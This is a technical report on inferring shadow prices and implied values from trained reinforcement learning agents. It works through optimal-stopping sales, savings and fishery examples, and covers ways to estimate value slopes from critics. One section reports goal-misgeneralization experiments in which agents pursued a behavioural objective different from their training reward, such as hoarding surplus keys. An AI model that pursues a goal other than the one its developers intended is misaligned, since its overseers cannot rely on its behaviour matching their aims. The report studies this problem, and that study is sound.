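# Recovering implicit values and shadow prices from trained reinforcement learning policies

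## What a trained agent's values could mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in some environment, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Companies have used the method to dispatch taxis and price hotel rooms, and researchers have used it to master Go and dozens of Atari games. Training produces a rule for choosing actions. An agent that turns down a low offer for a seat today, because a better one may come tomorrow, acts as if the seat had a certain worth, even though nobody wrote that value into the rule.

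Economists use the term "shadow price" for a value that has no market price and so must be inferred. For a trained agent, a shadow price is the value, in units of reward, of one more unit of a resource or of a slightly looser limit. This definition doesn't specify to whom the extra unit is valuable or how the agent is assumed to use it. Different assumptions give at least four different numbers, and all four can differ even in a very small example.

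### Reward and value

An agent begins each step in a state: a description of its situation, ideally so complete that the past adds nothing to a forecast of the future. It takes an action, collects a reward (a single number) and lands in the next state. Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

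$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and when it is 1, a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now.

A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions if it randomises. A value function gives the expected return from each state, for a stated policy π:

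$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[G_t \mid S_t = s\right]$$

Reward is the signal an agent receives at each step of training, and value is a forecast of its future reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates the difference with a drone that serves a crowd of network users while its battery runs low. Hovering over the crowd brings high reward now but perhaps a dead battery soon, while flying to the charger cuts the reward now but may well raise the return. The charger can therefore have a high value even though the drone gets no reward for being there. The same is true of most resources. A full tank or a warehouse of stock earns no reward by itself, and its value comes from what the agent will later do with it. This is why the definition of value includes the policy. The charger has a high value if the drone returns to its users after charging, but no value if the drone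 stays parked.

In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) warns against translating reward as utility, which readers from economics may want to do. A reward is a known function that somebody specifies from outside and the algorithm maximises, whereas utility belongs to the decision-maker and an analyst has to recover it from choices. An analyst studying a trained agent often has the reward function, but that does not establish whether the agent also has something like a utility, or whether the two match.

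Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value function. The two learn together. When an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. After training, engineers usually freeze the policy and deploy it, and the actor can then run without the critic.

### Two reasons to want the numbers

In one sense, a trained agent's values could be amounts of money. An airline that gets a request for a cheap seat must decide whether to hold the seat for a later customer who would pay more. As a rule of thumb, it uses the bid price, which *Revenue Management without Demand Forecasting* (2023) defines as the revenue the airline can expect to lose by having one seat fewer. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (2021) writes this as $V_t(x) - V_t(x-1)$, where the value function $V_t(x)$ is the revenue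 expected from $x$ seats left at time $t$. If the value function is right, the airline accepts any fare above the bid price and refuses the rest.

The value function is rarely exactly right. *Bellman Error Minimization Via Linear Programming Normalization* (2026) counts $10^{23}$ combinations of state and time for a typical network with ten resources, a hundred units of each and a thousand time steps. That table is too large to compute, so firms approximate. But any value function, good or bad, produces a bid price and with it a complete accept-or-refuse policy. *Learned spatial opportunity cost admission for ride-hailing with calibrated thresholds* (2026) addresses this by tuning the accept-or-refuse rule on the revenue it earns from separate streams of ride requests, instead of applying the approximate learned prices with a fixed cut-off.

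The other reason is that an agent can do well in training and still have learned to pursue something other than the reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is 10 for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimise the "behavioural objective".

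A second game of theirs bears more directly on prices. The agent walks a maze with keys and chests, earns reward only for opening chests, and uses up one key on each. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worth nothing under the game's rules. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before it opened the last chests, as if the surplus keys were worth something, although the detour brought no extra reward and, with discounting, lost some.

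### A seller with three days

A seller has three days to sell some identical units. Each morning the seller is offered one price, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, independently of the other days. Each day the seller either sells one unit, for a reward equal to that price, or waits, for a reward of 0. The seller does not discount future rewards (γ = 1), and any units left after the third day are worthless.

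The single-unit case is a classic problem. In *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution*, Gnedin (2026) traces it to Cayley's puzzle about lottery tickets in an urn, the first optimal stopping problem, and to Moser's later version with uniform draws. The problem is solved by working backwards from the end.

On the last day the seller should take anything, and on average it gets 0.5. With two days left, refusing today's price means falling back on that 0.5, so the seller should accept any price of at least 0.5. Half the time the price clears this bar, and then it averages 0.75; the other half the seller falls back on 0.5. The average of the two is 0.625. With three days left the fallback is 0.625, which becomes the new bar. The price clears it with probability 0.375 and then averages 0.8125, and so the whole position is worth 0.695. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian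 arrival of offers*, gives the recursion behind these steps, where $\mu_n$ is the value of one unit with $n$ days left:

$$\mu_0 = 0, \qquad \mu_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mu_{n-1}^2\right)$$

Each number in the sequence is both an expected revenue and a minimum acceptable price. For example, 0.625 is the revenue that a seller with two days left can expect, and it is also the lowest price that a seller with three days left should accept. In Katriel's derivation, this holds for any distribution of offers, because a seller who refuses an offer is left with the value of carrying on, and that value is therefore the cut-off. Gnedin's description of it as a peculiar feature of the uniform distribution seems too narrow.

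With two units there is more to keep track of. (The literature knows this as the multiple house selling problem, as *Optimal insurance purchase strategies via optimal multiple stopping times* (2013) notes, with $k$ identical houses in place of the units.) Write $V_n(k)$ for the best expected revenue with $n$ days left and $k$ units. Selling today earns the price $p$ and leaves $k-1$ units for tomorrow; waiting leaves $k$:

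$$V_n(k) = \mathbb{E}\,\max\{\,p + V_{n-1}(k-1),\ \ V_{n-1}(k)\,\}$$

The seller should therefore sell exactly when $p \ge V_{n-1}(k) - V_{n-1}(k-1)$. The right-hand side is the opportunity cost, the revenue that the unit sold would have added from tomorrow on. *Dynamic Demand Management for Parcel Lockers* (2024) gives the same condition for delivery requests to a bank of lockers. The best policy accepts a feasible request if and only if the immediate reward is at least the opportunity cost of the space.

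With one day left, the seller can sell only one unit, so a second adds nothing and two units are worth 0.5. With two days left, the seller should sell one unit each day at any price, for an expected total of 1.0. With three days left, the seller can skip one day. Selling today leaves one unit and two days, worth 0.625, while waiting leaves two units and two days, worth 1.0. The difference, 0.375, is the lowest price the seller should accept on the first day. The value of the whole position is 0.625 plus the expected larger of $p$ and 0.375, which is 0.570, for a total of 1.195.

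| Days left | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Added by the second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 1.0 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 1.195 | 0.5 |

On the first day, an optimal seller refuses anything under 0.625 if it holds one unit, and anything under 0.375 if it holds two. The second unit is worth less than the first because the seller has only a few good days on which to sell both. *Multiple Stopping Options on a Geometric Random Walk* (2026) proves a similar result for a financial contract with several exercise rights, where each additional right adds less value than the one before. Down each column, a unit's worth rises with the time left, as airline bid prices do for a fixed number of seats.

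In the table, a single unit is worth 0.695 with three days left, yet the seller should accept 0.625 for it. The unit is worth 0.695 before the seller has seen the first day's price. After seeing that price, the seller can either sell or keep the unit overnight with two draws left, and a unit kept overnight is worth 0.625. Two shadow prices are comparable only if they are taken at the same moment. From here on, that moment is the first evening, when the seller has a unit it could have sold and two days remain.

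### Four quantities

The **optimal marginal value** of a unit is how much it adds to the return of the best possible policy. On the first evening, this is $V_2(k) - V_2(k-1)$. Using the values just derived, it is 0.625 for the only unit and 0.375 for the second of two.

The **own-policy marginal value** is how much the unit adds to the return of the policy the agent actually follows. The formula is the same, with $V^{\pi}$ in place of the optimal values. *Constant Approximation for Network Revenue Management with Markovian-Correlated Customer Arrivals* (2023) uses this quantity in deciding whether to serve a customer. There, it is the extra reward that a given policy would collect later if the firm turned the customer away and kept the capacity.

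The **implied price** of a unit is the value at which the agent's choices would make sense. Researchers can find it by varying the offer for the unit and noting where the agent switches between keeping it and giving it up.

The **critic's estimate** is the change in the critic's output when one unit is added to the state.

Take a seller with one unit who accepts any price. It sells on the first day at 0.9, and it also sells at 0.02. A seller who lets a unit go for next to nothing acts as if keeping it overnight were worth nothing, so the implied price is 0. (Strictly, the sales show only that the worth is no higher than 0. A seller who would pay to be rid of its stock would behave the same way, and offers below 0 never come up to tell the two apart.)

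Now suppose someone blocks the first day's sale and returns the unit that evening. The next morning the seller accepts whatever price appears, which averages 0.5. This is the unit's own-policy marginal value. The best policy would earn an average of 0.625 from the same unit. So 0, 0.5 and 0.625 are all defensible answers to the question of what the unit is worth to this seller that evening.

The critic can supply a fourth number. If it had learned the seller's own returns perfectly, it would give 0.5. But under its own policy, this seller never carries its only unit into the second day. A critic that learned only from the seller's sales has no example of that state, so its output there is an extrapolation. Rawat gives a small example of how large the error can be. A policy keeps an engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, and the data cover every combination of mileage and action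 except replacement at high mileage. Rawat sets the missing estimate ten units too high and solves for the other three. Each of those three estimates equals the reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next, so they pass the standard internal check perfectly. But they are wrong by between 7.36 and 9.00, when the true values lie between about 4 and 5.3.

A shadow price is a difference between two values, so errors of this sort cancel if the critic overstates both values by the same amount. In Rawat's case they cancel only in part. At low mileage, the true gap between the values of keeping and replacing the engine is 1.03, and the estimated gap is 1.85.

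The quantities have no fixed order either. The next table adds two stubborn sellers, each of which insists on its own minimum price every day, including the last. All the sellers have one unit on the first evening. The table has no column for the critic because the policy does not determine the critic's output.

| Seller | Optimal marginal value | Own-policy marginal value | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|
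| Best policy | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Accepts any price | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Insists on 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.181 | 0.9 |
| Insists on 0.544 | 0.625 | 0.544 | 0.544 |

The seller who insists on 0.9 values the unit at more than it is worth under any policy, and usually fails to sell it. The own-policy value of a single unit can't exceed the optimal value, because no policy earns more than the best one, but the own-policy marginal value of a second unit can. The seller who accepts any price makes 1.0 from two units in two days and 0.5 from one, so the second unit adds 0.5 to its return, compared with 0.375 under the best policy. The second unit adds more for this seller because it uses a single unit poorly. A high own-policy marginal value therefore doesn't show that an agent manages the resource well.

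### When the four agree

The four quantities are equal when the policy is optimal and the critic is accurate. An optimal agent's own return is the best possible return, so the first two quantities are the same by definition. An optimal policy starts selling exactly when the price reaches the opportunity cost, so the implied price also equals the opportunity cost. An accurate critic reproduces the policy's values, and therefore the difference between them.

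A well-trained agent can have a nearly perfect own-policy marginal value and a noticeably wrong implied price. Suppose the seller with two days left accepts any offer of 0.4 or more when it should hold out for 0.5. Its implied price is off by 0.1, but its expected revenue drops only from 0.625 to 0.62, which is an instance of the envelope argument. Because training optimizes revenue, it does little to correct an error that reduces revenue by less than one per cent.

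Conversely, if the price at which an agent switches equals its own-policy marginal value in every state, then the policy is optimal. On the last day a kept unit earns nothing, so the seller must accept any offer. That makes a unit worth 0.5 on the evening before, so the seller must switch at 0.5 with two days left. Repeating this reasoning back to the first day gives the best seller's switching prices. An auditor could in principle run this check without computing the best policy, but the check has to cover every state. The seller who insists on 0.544 passes it on the first evening by coincidence, but still earns less than it could because it refuses reasonable offers on the last day, when it has nothing to wait for.

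Some agents have no separate actor and act directly on their value estimates, like an airline that compares each fare with an approximate bid price. The price implied by their actions equals the price from their value estimates by construction, so the agreement is no evidence that either is right.

### Which one does the agent "value"?

For a firm, the optimal marginal value is the most useful of these measures. It is the right number for deciding whether to buy another unit and use it as well as possible, and it is unaffected by the agent's mistakes. But it is a poor description of the agent, because it depends only on the task and the reward. In the table, it is 0.625 for every seller, including one that gives units away. In the maze with surplus keys, it is zero for keys beyond the number of chests, but the agent did not behave as if those extra keys were worthless. Calculating the value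 also requires the best policy, which people often cannot compute for the problems they train agents on.

The own-policy marginal value depends on the agent, and an experimenter can measure it without access to the agent's internals by running the policy many times with an extra unit and many times without, then comparing the average returns. The difference is a sound measure of how much the unit helps according to the training reward, but calling it "what the agent values" confuses benefiting from something with caring about it. For example, suppose a seller tosses a coin each day to decide whether to sell. A unit kept on the first evening adds 0.375 to the seller's expected return, but it would be odd to say that the seller values stock when a coin toss makes its decisions.

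Someone who holds that values show in trade-offs will prefer the implied price. It measures what the agent gives up and for how much, requires only behaviour, and is the nearest thing here to utility in Rawat's sense. The coin-tossing seller has no implied price, which seems right because its chance of selling does not depend on the offer. The measure's weakness is that choices reflect forecasts as well as preferences. Suppose two sellers with two days left both accept any offer of 0.3 or more. One has wrongly learned that tomorrow's price will average 0.3, and wants as much revenue as it can get. The other correctly forecasts a price of 0.5 but values tomorrow's income at only 60 per cent of today's. They sell at the same prices on the same days, so both have an implied price of 0.3, and their choices do not reveal which seller is mistaken and which is impatient. Telling them apart requires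 a different experiment, such as one that changes what the sellers know about tomorrow.

The critic's estimate is one candidate for a value inside the agent, but it can differ from what the actor pursues. It is an explicit number, trained to forecast return, and an observer can read it directly, even for states the agent has not reached. Although an actor learns partly from its critic's forecasts, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of their CoinRun agent had learned different goals. Once the policy is frozen, the critic no longer affects the agent's actions. If the critic of the seller who accepts any price were deleted, or replaced with one that values a kept unit at a million, the seller would still sell at 0.02.

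## Marginal values from the slope of a value function

The seller's stock came in whole units, so each marginal value was a difference between two values. Money, fuel and fish can vary almost continuously, so their marginal value is the slope of the value function, $V'(s)$, which is the rate at which the expected return rises with the resource $s$. Differentiating the equation that defines the value function splits this slope into parts, one of which depends on how the policy changes as the resource increases. That part normally vanishes for an optimal agent but usually doesn't for other agents, and leaving it out can then give a badly wrong price.

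### Differentiating the value of a fixed policy

Suppose an agent holds an amount $s$ of one resource and its policy gives a definite action $\pi(s)$, also a number. An action $a$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leaves an amount $f(s,a)$ for the next step. The value function of this policy satisfies

$$V(s) = r(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma V(f(s, \pi(s)))$$

Rawat distinguishes prediction, which means finding $V$ for a given policy, from control, which means searching for the best policy. Pricing a trained agent's resources is prediction, because the analyst takes the policy as it stands, good or bad.

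Now differentiate both sides. The resource enters directly and also through the action. With subscripts for partial derivatives and $s_+$ for the amount left at the next step,

$$V'(s) = r_s + \gamma V'(s_+)\, f_s + \pi'(s)\,\big[\, r_a + \gamma V'(s_+)\, f_a \,\big]$$

The first two terms give the marginal value of the resource if the action stays the same. They add any extra reward now to the value of the extra resource left over, valued at the next step's slope. The last term comes from the change in the action. The factor $\pi'(s)$ is how much the action changes for each extra unit of resource, and the bracket is the marginal value of increasing the action, counting both the immediate reward and the effect on the remaining resource.

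An optimal agent picks the action that maximises $r(s,a) + \gamma V(f(s,a))$. At a smooth interior maximum, the derivative of this expression with respect to the action is zero. The bracket is therefore zero, and the last term disappears however strongly the action responds. This is the envelope theorem. The same zero slope explains why the seller who accepted 0.4 instead of 0.5 lost so little revenue. Away from the optimum, the bracket is generally not zero, so the result also depends on the policy's slope.

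There is an exception for actions pressed against a limit. An optimal agent that would like to spend more than it has will spend everything, and its bracket is positive. If more resource also loosens the limit, the last term survives even though the agent is optimal. (The derivation also needs $\pi$ and $V$ to have slopes in the first place, which policies that jump do not.)

### Spending from a stock of wealth

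An agent lives off its savings. In each period it spends an amount $c$ of its wealth $w$ and receives a reward of $\ln c$, so each further unit of spending adds less reward. The unspent wealth grows by a fixed factor $R$. The discount factor is 0.95 and wealth is 100.

Take any policy that spends a fixed fraction of wealth. Doubling its wealth doubles its spending in every future period, which adds $\ln 2$ to every reward. Since $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \cdots = 20$, the return goes up by $20 \ln 2$. The value function must therefore have the form

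$$V(w) = A + 20 \ln w, \qquad V'(w) = \frac{20}{w}$$

The constant $A$ depends on the fraction and on $R$. The slope depends on neither, and at a wealth of 100 it is 0.2.

The best fraction to spend is $1 - 0.95$, or 5%. The optimal spender consumes 5, and its last unit of spending earns $1/5 = 0.2$. A unit saved is also worth 0.2, so the spender has no reason to shift anything between spending and saving.

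Another agent consumes 10% of its wealth. Its last unit of spending earns only $1/10 = 0.1$, yet its own-policy marginal value is still 0.2. In the slope equation, the agent spends 0.1 of an extra unit, which earns 0.1 per unit and so adds 0.01. It saves the other 0.9, which is worth $0.95 \times 20/90 = 0.211$ per unit to it and so adds 0.19. Holding the agent's spending at 10 and dropping the equation's last term would give 0.211 instead of 0.2. For the optimal spender, the two calculations agree.

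Spending 10 would make sense if a saved unit were worth 0.1, so the implied price is 0.1. That is less than half of what a saved unit brings this agent.

| Spends each period | Optimal marginal value | Own-policy marginal value | Implied price | Return lost against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (best) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 197.9 |

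The 10% spender loses as much value as the optimal spender would if it lost 28% of its wealth. The three value functions are parallel curves at different heights, so this loss doesn't show in the slope, and an own-policy marginal value that equals the optimal one is no evidence that the policy is good.

The agreement in the third column is specific to logarithmic utility and fixed spending fractions, and it can fail under a different spending rule. If savings grow by a factor of $R = 1/0.95$ each period, an optimal agent that starts with 100 spends 5 and the remaining 95 grows back to 100, so it spends 5 in every period. A second agent that always spends 5, whatever its wealth, behaves identically from the same start and earns the same return. With one more unit of initial wealth, the optimal agent would spend slightly more each period and increase its return by about 0.2, while the second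 agent would never spend the extra unit and would gain nothing.

Two agents with identical records of past behaviour can have different marginal values, because the slope depends on what a policy would do with an amount it has never held. Finding the slope therefore requires changing the amount and running the policy, or reading the policy's rule directly.

### Pricing fish under the rules in force

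In the textbook fishery model from resource economics, a single planner manages a fish stock optimally, and the slope of the planner's value function is the shadow price of a fish left in the sea. *New insights from the canonical fisheries model* (Nævdal and Skonhoft, 2018) shows that whenever the planner catches anything, this price equals the benefit of the last fish caught. When the stock is low enough, the planner should catch nothing, and the benefit of catching a first fish is only a lower bound on the price. Under the paper's assumptions, the price rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. We can therefore infer much less about the planner's price from a zero catch than from a positive one.

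Real fisheries have quotas, closed seasons and competing boats, and nobody is maximising the fishery's total benefits. *Natural capital* (Fenichel and Abbott, 2014) derives a price for fish in the stock under these conditions. It takes as given the existing rule $x(s)$, which links the state of the stock to fishing effort, and calculates how much one more fish adds to the discounted benefits under that rule. In this report's terms, the price is an own-policy marginal value, where the policy is the combined behaviour of regulators and fishers.

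Time now runs continuously. The stock changes at a rate $\dot{s} = G(s) - h(s, x(s))$, natural growth minus harvest. Society receives net benefits at a rate $D(s, x(s))$ and discounts them at a rate $\delta$. The value $V(s)$ is the discounted total, and the price $p(s)$ is its slope. These satisfy the condition any asset satisfies, that the return on it equals its dividend plus its gain in value:

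$$\delta V = D + p\,\dot{s}$$

Differentiating with respect to the stock and solving for the price gives

$$p = \frac{D_s + \dot{p}}{\delta - (G_s - h_s)}$$

$D_s$ is the extra yearly benefit from one more unit of stock, and $\dot{p}$ is the rate at which the price is changing, which is a capital gain or loss for whoever holds the fish. In the denominator, $G_s$ is the extra growth from one more unit and $h_s$ is the extra harvest it attracts. An extra fish should be discounted at a rate below $\delta$ if it multiplies, but above $\delta$ if it mostly draws more boats, since it will soon be caught.

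The slope of the rule enters twice, because effort responds to the stock in both the benefits and the harvest:

$$D_s = \frac{\partial D}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial D}{\partial x}\,x'(s), \qquad h_s = \frac{\partial h}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\,x'(s)$$

The terms in $x'(s)$ sum to $x'(s)\left[\frac{\partial D}{\partial x} - p\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\right]$. The bracket, which also appeared in the discrete derivation, is the benefit of a little more effort minus the value of the fish that effort removes. An optimal manager chooses effort so that the bracket is zero.

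Fenichel and Abbott applied the equation to reef fish in the Gulf of Mexico as managed before 2005, when the stock had settled at 24% of the size it would reach without fishing. Because the stock was constant, $\dot{p} = 0$, and we can check the price by hand from their calibrated numbers. One more pound of fish adds about \$0.73 a year to the fleet's net revenue. It also adds 0.20 pounds a year of growth but raises the catch by 0.42, so the extra pound shrinks at about 22% a year. Adding the 2% discount rate gives 0.24, and the price is 0.73 divided by 0.24. With unrounded figures, this comes to \$3.08, the price they report.

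The same calibration shows how much the rule's slope matters. If fishing effort stayed constant instead of rising with the stock, an extra pound would last longer and be worth about \$7. The fishers' response reduces that value by more than half. Dividing the yearly benefit by the discount rate, which Fenichel and Abbott say is common, would give about \$37.

The implied price is even further off. At the settled stock, the last crew-day of fishing costs \$153 and lands about 49 pounds, worth \$131. Effort that high would make sense only if a pound left in the sea were worth minus \$0.45. Presumably no boat owner believes this, since the average crew-day lands 89 pounds and makes money, and no boat pays for the fish it takes from the others. But minus \$0.45 is the price at which the fishery's rule would make sense as a single policy, and it has the opposite sign from the \$3.08 that a living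 pound actually contributes under that rule.

When the stock is still changing, $\dot{p}$ is unknown because nobody can observe the price of a fish in the sea. Fenichel and Abbott replace it with a polynomial in the stock and choose the coefficients so that the pricing equation holds as nearly as possible at many stock sizes. In a test on a simulated fishery with a known answer, the mean error was 0.007%. That fishery was optimally managed, because known answers are hard to get otherwise, so the test provides little evidence about the cases in which the rule's slope matters most. For the Gulf, they compare their estimate with the price of tradable red snapper quota shares, which was \$8.73 a pound in 2007 and \$25 in 2011, and find their lower figure reasonable for a worse-managed fishery. The comparison is loose because red snapper is one of the more valuable species in the group and the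 rules had changed by then.

### Cod, herring and sprat

With several resources, more of one can change the worth of another. Yun, Hutniczak and colleagues (2017), in *Ecosystem-based management and the wealth of ecosystems*, a study that the American ocean agency NOAA keeps in its public repository, priced three Baltic fish together. The four authors are Seong Do Yun, Barbara Hutniczak, Joshua Abbott and Eli Fenichel, so the last two also wrote the 2014 paper. Yun, Hutniczak and colleagues (2016), in *The Wealth of Ecosystems*, a conference draft of the study, describe their method as an extension of the one from 2014. For stock $i$ the pricing equation gains a sum over the other stocks:

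$$p_i = \frac{D_{s_i} + \dot{p}_i + \sum_{j \ne i} p_j\, \dfrac{\partial \dot{s}_j}{\partial s_i}}{\delta - \dfrac{\partial \dot{s}_i}{\partial s_i}}$$

Each new term is the effect of one more unit of stock $i$ on the growth of stock $j$, multiplied by the price of $j$. Cod eat herring and sprat, so part of a herring's value comes from the cod growth it supports. For the same reason, the equation subtracts the value of the herring and sprat a cod eats from the value of the cod.

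To find the prices, Yun and colleagues took 20 sizes for each stock and simulated the fishery at all 8,000 combinations. At each one, a model of 411 Polish vessels chose its most profitable catch within its quotas, and the simulation recorded the fleet's profit and the rate of change of each stock. The researchers then wrote the value function as a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family for approximating functions over an interval, with unknown coefficients. The coefficients had to satisfy

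$$\delta V = D + \sum_i \dot{s}_i\, \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_i}$$

as closely as possible at the 8,000 points, by least squares. The slopes of the fitted polynomial are the prices.

The method adjusts a flexible function until it nearly satisfies the equation that defines the value of a fixed policy, which is close to how a critic learns. The fit uses no observed prices or returns. A small error in the equation does not guarantee a small error in the value, as Rawat's engine example showed.

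Yun and colleagues found that herring and sprat have higher shadow prices than their market value suggests, and cod a lower one. The species are also complements, because more of the prey raises the shadow price of the predator. *Holistic management makes ecosystems healthier, people wealthier* (Dennehy, 2017) reports Fenichel's statement that the value of the cod stock went up with more herring or sprat even if the cod stock itself stayed the same.

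The prices also depend on the management rule, as own-policy values should. Fenichel estimated the wealth stored in the fishery at just over €1.2 billion under the old rule, which set quotas species by species. He estimated it at just under €1.5 billion under a planned rule that treats the species together and lets boats take cod at nearly twice the rate.

Yun, Fenichel and Abbott (2026) still develop the software for these calculations. Its manual, *Package {capn}*, cites their 2026 extension of the method to risky stocks.

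### Estimating the slope for a trained agent

An analyst studying a trained agent rarely has growth functions and harvest equations to differentiate. There are three practical ways to estimate the slope, and they don't all measure the same quantity.

The method that needs the least computation is to differentiate the critic. A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients during training, applies the chain rule through all of them. One backward pass gives the slope of the critic's output with respect to every input. These slopes are exact for the function the critic has learned, but they are only estimates of the true marginal values, because that function may be wrong.

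The measured slope can be wrong for two reasons. First, engineers usually rescale a network's inputs. If the critic receives wealth divided by 1,000, a slope of 0.2 per unit of wealth appears as 200 until the analyst divides by 1,000. Second, some critics also take an action as input and estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return from taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. Differentiating such a critic with the action held fixed leaves out how the policy's action changes with the state. For the agent that spends 10% of its wealth, even a perfect critic of this kind would give 0.211. Differentiating $Q(s, \pi(s))$ through the actor as well gives the correct value of 0.2.

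Paired simulation estimates the own-policy marginal value without the critic, by comparing runs with and without an extra unit of the resource. The analyst divides the difference in returns by the gap in the resource to get a slope, but this estimate is noisy. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 across runs, and the analyst starts the spender at 99 in one run of each pair and at 101 in the other. If the runs are independent, it takes about 500,000 pairs to reduce the standard error of the slope to 0.01.

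Using the same random draws in both runs of a pair removes most of this noise. If savings grow at a random rate that is identical in the two runs, the agent that starts with 2% more wealth has 2% more in every later period too. The difference in return is then the same in every pair, so a single pair gives 0.2000. In most problems the difference will still vary between pairs, but shared draws reduce the noise wherever luck affects both runs alike. The method requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state. The programmer also has to tie each draw to an event, such as the weather on day 12, rather than to its place in the sequence. Otherwise, one changed action can give the two runs different draws for the same event.

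The third route is to train a critic on slopes from the start, as Paul Werbos's dual heuristic programming does. Its critic outputs an estimate $\lambda(s)$ of $V'(s)$, and the training target is the differentiated equation from the beginning of this section, with $\lambda$ in place of $V'$. If the critic for the 10% spender starts with a slope of zero everywhere, the first update gives $1/w$, the second gives $1.95/w$, and each later update closes 5% of the remaining distance to $20/w$.

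A critic that learns the slope directly is penalized during training for errors in the slope, which is the quantity the analyst wants. Training it requires the derivatives of the reward, the environment and the policy. An engineer with a physical model of a power plant may have these, but for a video game they usually don't exist in usable form. With several resources, a network that outputs each slope separately may also produce a set of slopes that no single value function could have.

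### Accurate values with inaccurate slopes

An ordinary critic trains on values, and a function can be close to another everywhere while its slope is wildly different. Take the spender's true value function and add a ripple:

$$\hat{V}(w) = V(w) + 0.01 \sin(1000\,w)$$

The ripple changes the value by at most 0.01, but it adds $10 \cos(1000\,w)$ to the slope, a change of up to 10 in either direction. Near a wealth of 100, where the true slope is 0.2, this critic's slope swings between about −9.8 and 10.2. The mean squared error of its values, the usual training score, is only 0.00005, so few engineers would suspect a problem from the score.

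A wider step reduces the error from ripples. The ripple changes the critic's value at any point by at most 0.01, so the difference between the values at 101 and 99, divided by 2, is off by at most 0.01. With 110 and 90, the error from the ripple is at most 0.001. Widening the step also adds some error because the true slope changes across it, but for this function the step from 90 to 110 adds only 0.0007. So where a critic is the only source, a difference over a sensible amount of the resource is usually safer than the exact derivative at a point.

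A wider step doesn't help when the training data never varied one resource on its own. Suppose an agent's fuel and remaining time always ran down together and were equal in every state the critic saw. Adding any multiple of (fuel − time) to the critic then leaves its values on the training data unchanged, but adds that multiple to the slope for fuel and subtracts it from the slope for time. The data determine only the sum of the two slopes, and how the critic divides that sum depends on incidental details of training. This problem seems more likely in practice than a high-frequency ripple, because resources often deplete together. Paired simulation can resolve it if the simulator can change one resource while holding the other fixed.

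The Baltic study also had trouble estimating slopes. Individual vessels changed their behaviour abruptly when a stock crossed some threshold, so the 8,000 simulated points formed a slightly bumpy surface whose derivatives were locally unstable. In the 2016 draft, higher-degree polynomials made the oscillations worse, so the researchers settled for cubic ones. For the published version, they first fitted smooth local surfaces to profit and growth, with typical errors between about 0.5% and 6% under the old management rule, and then used those surfaces to price the fish.

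The draft also estimated that the fishery's total wealth was negative for the first several simulated years, whereas Fenichel later cited €1.2 billion. The researchers had changed the range of stock sizes and parts of the biological model in between, so the smoothing may not be the cause. Still, the ecosystem's estimated value changed sign between two versions of the same study, even though both fitted their simulated profits closely.

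## Policies and value functions that cannot be differentiated

The slope equation requires the policy and the value function to be differentiable, and for many trained agents neither is at the points of most interest. For example, stock may come in whole units, or an agent that picks the highest-scoring action may switch abruptly when another action's score overtakes it. The resource is still worth something in these cases, but often a single number can't express how much. The analyst has to state the size and direction of the change in the resource, and sometimes how much noise there is in the agent's choices.

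### Two prices for a whole unit

An optimal seller starts the first day with one unit and three days left, a position worth 0.695. Losing the unit would reduce that value to zero, while gaining a second would raise it by 0.5 to 1.195. Both 0.695 and 0.5 are therefore optimal marginal values of stock at one unit. Before seeing a price, the seller should accept no less than 0.695 for the loss of its unit and pay no more than 0.5 for another. A seller with two units would lose 0.5 if one were taken away and gain 0.305 from a third, since with three units it would sell one every day for 1.5 in total.

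The parabola through 0, 0.695 and 1.195 has a slope of about 0.6 at one unit, but no trade in whole units has that price. Sah and Zhao (1990), in *Some envelope theorems for integer and discrete choice variables*, warn that treating whole-number choices as continuous can cause errors. A neural network that takes the number of units as an input also treats it as continuous. Its derivative at one unit depends on how it interpolates between whole numbers, where it had no training examples.

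For the optimal seller, the loss from removing a unit is always at least as large as the gain from adding one, because each further unit adds less. Under other policies, the gain can exceed the loss. For example, a seller that never sells its last unit loses nothing when that unit is taken away, but gains 0.5 from a second unit, which it sells on the first day whatever the price.

### A switch between two actions

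Let the state be a number $s$ between 0 and 1. Action A pays $s$, action B pays $1-s$, and then the task ends. The best policy takes B below 0.5 and A above it, so its value is the larger of $s$ and $1-s$. At 0.5 the two actions pay the same. The value is therefore continuous there, but it has a kink: its slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. A small change in $s$ in either direction raises the return. (The seller's value bends the other way.)

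An agent that switches at 0.6 takes the worse action between 0.5 and 0.6, and its value jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 at the switch.

Automatic differentiation misses the jump at $s = 0.6$ because it applies the chain rule only to the branch the program follows after comparing $s$ with 0.6. The resulting derivatives, −1 below 0.6 and +1 above it, are exact, but neither includes the 0.2 that the agent gains by crossing 0.6.

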